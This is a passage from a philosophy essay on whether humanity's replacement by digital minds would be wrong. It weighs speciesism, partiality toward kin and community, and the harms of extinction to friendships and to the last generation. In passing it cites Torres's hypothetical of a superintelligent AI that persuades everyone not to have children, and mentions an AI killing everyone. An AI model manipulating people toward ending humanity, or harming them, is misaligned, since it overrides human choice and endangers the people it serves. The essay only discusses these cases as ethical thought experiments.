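Williams's best-known case is closer to the replacement argument. Aliens who are wiser and better than us conclude that the universe would improve if they removed our prejudices, or removed us. Williams thinks we could resist out of loyalty to our species, much as a people might resist conquerors who want to absorb its culture. If the aliens were hostile, he thinks the only question left would be "Which side are you on?" (quoted in Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth*, 2011). Singer answers, "I'm on the side that does what is right", even in the fantastic case where a fair and far-sighted judge found that only our removal could prevent much greater injustice and misery. Savulescu says self-interest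 could justify resistance even if morality required surrender. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams was asking whether resistance could be justified ethically.

Nina Panickssery (2025), in *Why I am not a successionist*, uses family to make the same appeal. She would not sterilise or kill her relatives so that "smarter, kinder, happier people" could replace them, and she opposes replacing humanity for the same reason. She agrees that it would be hard to justify defining moral value in a way that required biological humans, but she objects to replacement because she prefers her own kind. She would accept very gradual change if each generation endorsed the next and gave rise to it, as happened when our ape ancestors evolved into us. She contrasts this with an imagined case in which chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas eventually become clever and morally good,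 peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over.

The comparison with family is a strong argument against killing or sterilising people, but Shiller's proposal includes neither, and nobody yet loves the humans who would be born in 2300. Her objection to gradual replacement must therefore rest on attachment to a line of descent. Many people have this attachment, and hope for grandchildren long before they have any. But it is less clear that the line has to be biological. Nell would resemble an adopted daughter more than a llama if her human parents brought her up and endorsed what she became.

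### The charge of speciesism

Critics call a preference for our own species speciesism, by analogy with racism and sexism. In *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) illustrate the problem with a man on a pier who can save either two drowning strangers or one other drowning person. If that person is his brother, it seems permissible to save him instead of the two. If that person is a stranger of the same race, their shared race does nothing to justify the choice. Defenders of partiality for humanity need to show that belonging to the same species is more like being brothers than like sharing a race.

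Williams points out that racists have rarely treated race as a sufficient reason to discriminate. They gave no explanation or, when challenged, made false claims about other people's intelligence or morals. "It's a human being" seems to work as a reason without such excuses. Savulescu replies that a racist could treat race as a basic reason too. Grau answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes do work, not how they must work. Grau's reading is fair, but a racist who gave up his excuses and simply preferred his own race would be no better. Williams himself accepts that favouring humans could still be a prejudice despite this difference.

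Pugh and colleagues suggest shared history as a better basis for partiality toward humanity. Only humans share the part of our biological and cultural history in which we developed the capacities that set us apart from other animals. They use two more burning-building cases to test how much partiality this justifies. In the first, a permanently unconscious human is in one room and a benevolent extra-terrestrial with all the capacities of a person is in another. They think we must save the extra-terrestrial. In the second, the human is also a person, and saving the human seems permissible to them. They tentatively conclude that partiality for humanity would be a weak reason, which applies only after we have met our duties to all persons.

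Races and nations also have histories, so the parallel remains. A man might want the village to stay white. He harms no one, but he offers white couples money to have children and hopes that nobody else will move in. Most people would find this ugly. They could say that black children who grew up in the village would carry on its choir and its fair just as well, so his wish has nothing to do with preserving its traditions. A successionist can make the same argument against Nell. This is a serious problem for anyone who insists that our successors must be human even if digital minds would continue everything else we love.

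The best reply is that race doesn't determine what a life is like, whereas being human affects almost all of it. People begin as babies, eat together, fall ill, grow old and bury their parents, and many of their songs are about these things. Someone can love that form of life without looking down on any other. But the reply gets weaker as digital lives come to resemble ours, and defenders of Williams have already allowed that physically very different beings could count as human. Savulescu imagines discovering that half of the people around us are made of silicon rather than carbon. He expects that we wouldn't mind much, and infers that species doesn't matter. Grau replies that the everyday idea of a human being matters, rather than the biological one, and that the silicon people would be human in the everyday sense. If so, a digital mind with a humanlike body and a human upbringing might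 also be human in that sense.

Speciesism would be most like racism if humans used it to justify mistreating existing digital minds. Enslaving a digital mind such as Nell, or deleting her to make room for a human, would wrong her whatever we felt about our own species. Never building her would deprive no one, at least on the person-affecting views of Narveson and others. A preference for human successors is therefore easier to defend before digital minds exist than afterwards.

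### Digital neighbours and distant humans

Partiality based on relationships might even favour digital minds. Suppose Nell, a digital mind, has lived next door to Ruth for thirty years, taught Ruth's children to sing and looked after Ruth when she was ill. If shared history justifies partiality, Ruth has more reason to favour Nell than to favour a human who will be born in the year 5000. Shulman and Bostrom warned that an appeal to community can favour the AIs who live among us over humans far away.

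Distance in time makes the problem worse. The blog essay *Alignment and succession: the ideology of successionism* argues that it is acceptable for people to protect their own lineage and to have goals "just because you have them", which it calls territoriality. One reader replied that a human civilisation 10,000 years from now would be no more "us" than a civilisation of posthuman AIs, and did not expect those humans' values to be any closer to the reader's own than the AIs' values.

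Ruth's closeness to Nell is a reason to treat Nell as one of the community and protect her from deletion, but not a reason to stop having human children, just as adopting a daughter gives parents no reason to do without their sons. Nor does it extend to the vast digital populations in the replacement argument, most of whom would never have met a human. Ruth's attachment to her community can also reach into the distant future, since she can want the choir to have altos in 2100 without knowing who they will be. The reader might not care about humanity in that way, but that would show only that the attachment is not universal.

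### Reasons that outsiders do not share

Loyalty to humanity gives no one outside humanity a reason to share it. A commenter who appears to be Panickssery wrote under her post that it would be weird to tell other people to prefer her family to theirs. Digital minds could be just as loyal to their own kind. Another reader of the essay on territoriality asked why AIs shouldn't adopt the same attitude and claim everything within reach.

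Some humans don't feel this loyalty either. As Grau explains, Williams thought that people have a reason to do something only if they could reach it by sound deliberation from what they already care about. On this view, a successionist who cared about nothing human might have no reason to keep humanity going. Few successionists are that detached. The researcher who told Samuel that the human spirit would live on in AI evidently cared about that spirit, and might conclude on reflection that text is a poor substitute for the people who wrote it.

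But these reasons are agent-relative, so they can be good reasons even if outsiders don't share them. As long as humans decide whether to create successors, their attachments are relevant to what they should do. Neither these attachments nor a digital population's loyalty to itself would settle the matter for an impartial judge.

Outsiders may still accept that everyone is permitted to favour their own. Parents accept that other parents favour their own children, and the comment under Panickssery's post expresses the hope that people will agree on the right to prefer their own families. If digital minds accepted this permission too, humans could maintain their villages without asking digital minds to love them. But humans would have to accept the same permission for digital minds, and it would not settle how to divide the land and energy that both needed.

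## The harm of breaking existing bonds

People's loyalty to their friends and communities counts against replacement only if replacement would damage what they are loyal to. The most obvious damage is to relationships. If every human died tomorrow, every human friendship and marriage would end too, but this loss may already be part of what makes the deaths bad, rather than a further harm. If nobody dies early, as in Shiller's gradual replacement, it is unclear which relationships, if any, would break.

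### Going extinct and being extinct

In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) distinguishes Going Extinct, the process or event that ends humanity, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. This is similar to the difference between dying and being dead. One person may fear only the pain of dying, while another would dread no longer existing even if dying were painless.

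Nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be bad to the extent that it caused suffering or cut lives short against people's will. Equivalence theorists think nothing else makes it bad. On their view, a catastrophe that killed everyone would be the worst possible only because it had the most victims. Further-loss theorists think the state of being extinct would also be bad, because it would prevent future happiness or art, or leave projects unfinished. Parfit thought the difference between 99% of people dying and everyone dying was much greater than the difference between peace and 99% dying.

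The two views disagree most sharply about childlessness. Henry Sidgwick, a utilitarian and further-loss theorist, thought a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Torres, who holds a qualified equivalence view, sees nothing bad in extinction if everyone freely chooses not to have children.

Existing friendships end during Going Extinct, since no friends are left afterwards. An equivalence theorist can therefore count their ending as bad, but only as a form of suffering or as part of what makes premature death bad. The permanent absence of friendship is part of Being Extinct. Digital minds who were friends with each other would prevent that absence, but not the loss of any friendship that people have now.

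Defining humanity broadly enough to include digital minds, as Bostrom does, doesn't help either. Torres points out that under such a definition, an AI that killed everyone might not cause human extinction, but Ruth and Ben's friendship would still end.

### Four losses and the risk of counting twice

Suppose Ben dies suddenly at 50 but would otherwise have lived to 80 and stayed friends with Ruth. According to the deprivation account, which Cholbi (2015) describes in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, death is bad for Ben to the extent that it deprives him of a better life. Suppose those thirty years would have been worth 300 units to him, including 60 from his friendship with Ruth. The friendship would have been worth another 60 to her.

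Ruth's grief harms her, so we can add it, say as 15 units, to what Ben loses. She also loses Ben's company, which would be a loss even if she were resilient and hardly grieved. But if the 60 units already measured everything his death did to her life, adding 15 for grief would count the grief twice.

Ben's 300 units already include his loss of the friendship, but Ruth's loss is counted separately because she is still alive. The total loss from his death is therefore 300 + 60 + 15, or 375 units. Adding another 60 for what Ben loses as a friend would count that loss twice. If they die together, and Ruth's remaining years would also have been worth 300 units to her, the total is 600, which already includes what the friendship was worth to each of them.

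The end of a friendship is bad mainly because it prevents the years the friends would have had together. The 60 units are the value of those years, so adding the loss of the friendship's future would count it twice. There is a further loss to add only if the friendship has value beyond what it is worth to the friends, as Laitinen and Nebel are inclined to think.

The end of a chain linking generations is a different loss, because it is not part of anyone's death. *Why prevent human extinction?* (Fanciullo, 2024) discusses two versions of it. Scheffler thinks the value of humanity itself gives us reason to extend the chain in conditions that let people flourish. Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard argue that if we let humanity end, we would wrong past people who made grave sacrifices for later generations. A total utilitarian already counts the lives that unborn people would have had, including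 their friendships, so the end of the chain adds to the loss only if the chain matters for some other reason.

Fanciullo argues that no such additional value is plausible, including the final value that Frick attributes to humanity. Suppose that continuing the chain is worth 10 units in itself, and that the future lives in it would have a combined well-being of −5. Continuing would then be better than dying out through childlessness, although the lives would be bad on balance. A defender could say that the chain has no value in such cases, but that line is hard to draw without being arbitrary. She could also accept the result, since people often give up a little well-being for other things they value. But this trade is harder to accept when the people who bear the loss are not the ones who value the chain.

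### How many friendships would leave a survivor

A simple model shows why grief cannot be the whole harm. Suppose a share *p* of a large population dies at the same moment, and chance alone decides who. For any two friends, the probability that both die is *p*², and the probability that neither does is (1 − *p*)². The expected share of friendships with exactly one survivor is therefore

2*p*(1 − *p*)

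| Share of people who die | Neither friend dies | Exactly one dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 1% | 18% | 81% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 1.98% | 98.01% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The share of friendships in which one friend dies and the other is left bereaved peaks when half of the people die and is zero when everyone does. If bereavement were the only harm in ending friendships, a disaster that killed everyone would do no harm of this kind, while one that killed one person in ten would do a great deal.

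The few survivors of a very large disaster would be very lonely. If 99% of people died, a survivor who had five close friends would have about a 95% chance of losing all of them. We could allow for this by assuming that grief grows with the square of the number of friends lost. If everyone had five friends, total grief would then peak when about 63% of people died, rather than 50%, but extinction would still involve no grief because no one would be left to grieve.

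Real disasters differ from the model in two ways. Friends often live near each other, so they are more likely to die together than chance would suggest, leaving fewer people bereaved. And a catastrophe that took a week would leave many people grieving for several days. Torres adds that such people could not comfort each other with the thought that it was not the end of the world. In Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man*, a plague leaves Lionel Verney as the only human alive, and much of his distress is loneliness.

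Even so, the model shows that when everyone dies at once, most of the harm to friendships must be what the dead friends miss. An Epicurean, who thinks death cannot harm the person who dies, would have to say that painless, instantaneous extinction harms neither Ruth nor Ben, and their friendship would not change that. On the deprivation account, the friendship is part of what each of them loses by dying.

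In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) explains why dying together might still seem worse than this. He thinks people would rather die before those they love, partly because the pain of losing each of them is then "folded into" their own death. Dying together would suit everyone if that were all they wanted, but people also want some of their friends to live on and remember them, so that the future seems "more like a party one had to leave early" than a gathering of strangers. Sudden extinction would frustrate this wish, even if nobody lived to find out.

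### Four ways of being replaced

How many relationships replacement would break depends on how it happened.

| How humans are replaced | Which human bonds end early | Which humans are left to grieve |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies suddenly and painlessly | All | None |
| Digital minds take the place of living people, one at a time | Nearly all | One friend from each pair |
| People choose to have no children, beside flourishing digital minds | None | Only those whom ordinary deaths bereave |
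| Everyone uploads | None if an upload is the same person, otherwise all | None |

Replacing living people one at a time, as in Hong's sequence, would cause the most bereavement. No two friends would be replaced at the same moment, so in every friendship one would outlive the other for a while. If a hundred people each had five close friends within the group, there would be 250 friendships and so 250 bereavements, and the last person would have lost all five friends. Ordinary death also leaves one friend to grieve for the other, but usually much later.

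If all humans died suddenly, no human would be left to mourn, but digital minds might grieve. Nell, the digital villager who has lived next door to Ruth for thirty years, would lose all her human friends at once. The closer humans and digital minds became before the replacement, the more bereavement it would cause.

Voluntary childlessness need not end any friendship early. Torres imagines a superintelligent AI that persuades everyone not to have children, so that humanity fades out over 120 years. Ruth and Ben would have no grandchildren, but this would not break an existing bond. Torres notes that humanity would also die out if the birth rate merely stayed too low. A few couples might then still have children, who would grow up with hardly any humans their own age and would not have chosen this.

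Uploading would not end any friendships if an upload is the same person as the human it came from. If it is a different person, and two friends named Ruth and Ben both uploaded, they would die and their replicas would carry on as friends without missing anyone. Uploading could still strain the friendship if only Ben did it and his mind then ran much faster than Ruth's.

The objection from broken bonds is therefore strongest against killing or removing living people, which Shiller rules out. It has little force against voluntary childlessness, and it counts against uploading only if an upload is a different person.

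### What the last generation would lose

Childlessness could still harm the last people in other ways, which Scheffler explores with two thought experiments. In the doomsday scenario, you live a normal lifespan but know that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. Much of the horror is that everyone you love who is still alive would die early. The infertility scenario, which comes from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, removes those early deaths. Nobody has given birth for more than 25 years, and the last people to be born are living out their natural lives.

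Scheffler thinks that people in the infertile world would lose confidence in much of what they do. Cancer researchers would have few patients left to help, artists would soon have no audience, and nobody could pass on a tradition. He suspects that even literature, food and sex might become less rewarding, because we understand a good life as part of a continuing human history. He makes some exceptions, including friendship, which he expects to keep much of its importance and perhaps to matter more as a source of comfort. But friends usually have interests outside the friendship, and it is hard to predict how the friendship would change if those interests came to seem pointless.

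Scheffler concludes from this that, in one respect, the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival or that of the people we love. Everyone now alive will be dead before long, and world leaders hold no crisis meetings about it, but they would if births stopped. If he is right, the chain of generations may matter more than existing bonds do.

Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the “Afterlife”*, replies that the infertility scenario combines two losses, since the people now alive will die and nobody will follow them. Suppose someone crosses a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. She can survive with either kind of fruit, but losing both would kill her. If both kinds together are worth 110 units, either alone is worth 100, and having neither is worth 0, then losing the apples first removes 10 units of value and losing the oranges next removes 100. This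 does not make oranges worth ten times as much as apples, because losing the oranges first would reverse the numbers. Likewise, the end of births may seem catastrophic only because we already expect everyone now alive to die.

A fairer test would ask people to choose between normal lives followed by future generations and indefinitely long lives for everyone now alive, with no successors. Hiller suspects that many people, perhaps most, would choose the long lives, because they know and love particular people who are alive now. No one would regard it as a tragedy if one set of future people were replaced by another equally happy set. Hiller admits that this view of what people would choose is an armchair guess, and some might refuse the long lives because they would expect endless life to become tedious. But the guess fits the earlier finding that love protects only people whom someone already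 loves.

Scheffler also says that he would rather die sooner and have humanity survive than live longer as the only human on Earth. This preference is weak evidence for his conclusion, because living on alone would also mean losing all his friends.

Others doubt that the last generation's lives would have to go badly. Timmerman, in *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, describes Alice, who is carving an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition when she learns there will be no more births. The same guests will enjoy it just as much, so she would be wrong to think her work had become less valuable. The value of a dinner between Ruth and Ben also doesn't depend on anybody remembering it in a hundred years. Timmerman thinks most people mainly pursue projects that benefit those already alive, and that new projects could compensate them for the ones they have to give up. People could still be right to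 lament the end of humanity, even if it made nobody's life worse overall. But someone who had always hoped to be a parent would find it harder to replace what she had lost than a researcher who could change fields.

Cholbi suggests that our distress at the thought of extinction may be sympathy for the last people, who might see their projects fail and their loved ones die one after another. In the infertile world, however, the last people would lose their friends no earlier than people do now. But they would have no one younger to get to know as their own generation died.

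### Why the loss falls on the final generations

If extinction mainly harms the last people, postponing it passes the harm on to others. In *A good exit*, Handfield starts from the fact that the universe will eventually become uninhabitable, so some generation has to be the last. Each generation enjoys private goods, which it produces for itself, and shared goods, which it receives when later generations continue its projects.

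Suppose each generation has 80 units of private goods and gets 10 more for each of the next two generations that exist. If there are five generations, the first three have 100 units each, the fourth has 90 and the fifth has 80. Adding a sixth raises the fourth generation to 100 and the fifth to 90, but leaves the sixth with 80. However long humanity lasts, the last two generations together have 30 units less than they would if they had 100 each.

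The fifth generation therefore has a strong reason to want a sixth, while people who lived long before have much less at stake. Handfield calls the main reasons against extinction partial because they depend on the attachments and projects of the people near the end. An impartial observer would also want those projects to succeed, but would see that whoever comes last will face the same disappointment. The lives of a sixth generation may be well worth living, which is a different kind of reason to add one, but that reason would apply at least as well to happier digital minds.

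The partial reasons can also tempt people to create lives not worth living. If conditions on Earth became unbearable, the fifth generation could still gain by having children to continue its work, even though the children would suffer. Handfield thinks humanity will almost certainly face this conflict if it survives long enough.

Treating generations as separate groups leaves out the relationships between them. Ruth gains more from her grandchildren than the knowledge that someone will finish her work. She can teach them to swim and argue with them at dinner. Most people in the last generation would probably lose more from having nobody younger to love than from having nobody to continue their research.

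### Whether digital successors would make up for the loss

Digital successors could restore some of the shared goods by carrying on human projects, though minds without bodies would have no use for a cure for cancer. Handfield thinks shared goods depend on cultural continuity, and that our successors need not be the same species. If aliens in a distant part of the universe happened to write the symphonies we had hoped our descendants would write, we would gain nothing. The same would be true if the symphonies came from a digital population with no connection to human culture.

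Scheffler is more doubtful. He accepts that nonhuman successors could offer some consolation, depending on what they were like and how their history related to ours, but doubts we would think them as good as human ones. One of his reasons is that they might not give people a personal connection to the future. But some digital minds could provide one. Nell would remember Ruth, miss her and tell stories about her, as a human neighbour would.

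Metz (2016) gives another reason for doubt in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*. He argues that much of the meaning in our lives comes from attachment to humanity's flourishing, not from contributing to it. A scientist who wanted only to contribute could be content for digital minds to use her results, but one who was attached to humanity would still have reason to mourn its loss, unless she came to see the digital minds as part of it.

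The consolation also has to be based on fact. Scheffler imagines a drug that would make people in the infertile world believe that humanity had a future. They might work with enthusiasm again, but we would not think that the drug had made their work worthwhile. If the last humans died believing that their digital neighbours would miss them, but those neighbours were not conscious, their comfort would depend on a false belief, as it does for the people who take the drug.

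If replacement cut a friendship short, no successor could make up for it. But replacement would not cut friendships short if it happened only because people chose not to have children. The last person in the village might still be sad that there were no human children, but if she had grown up with Nell, she would not be alone in the way Lionel Verney was.
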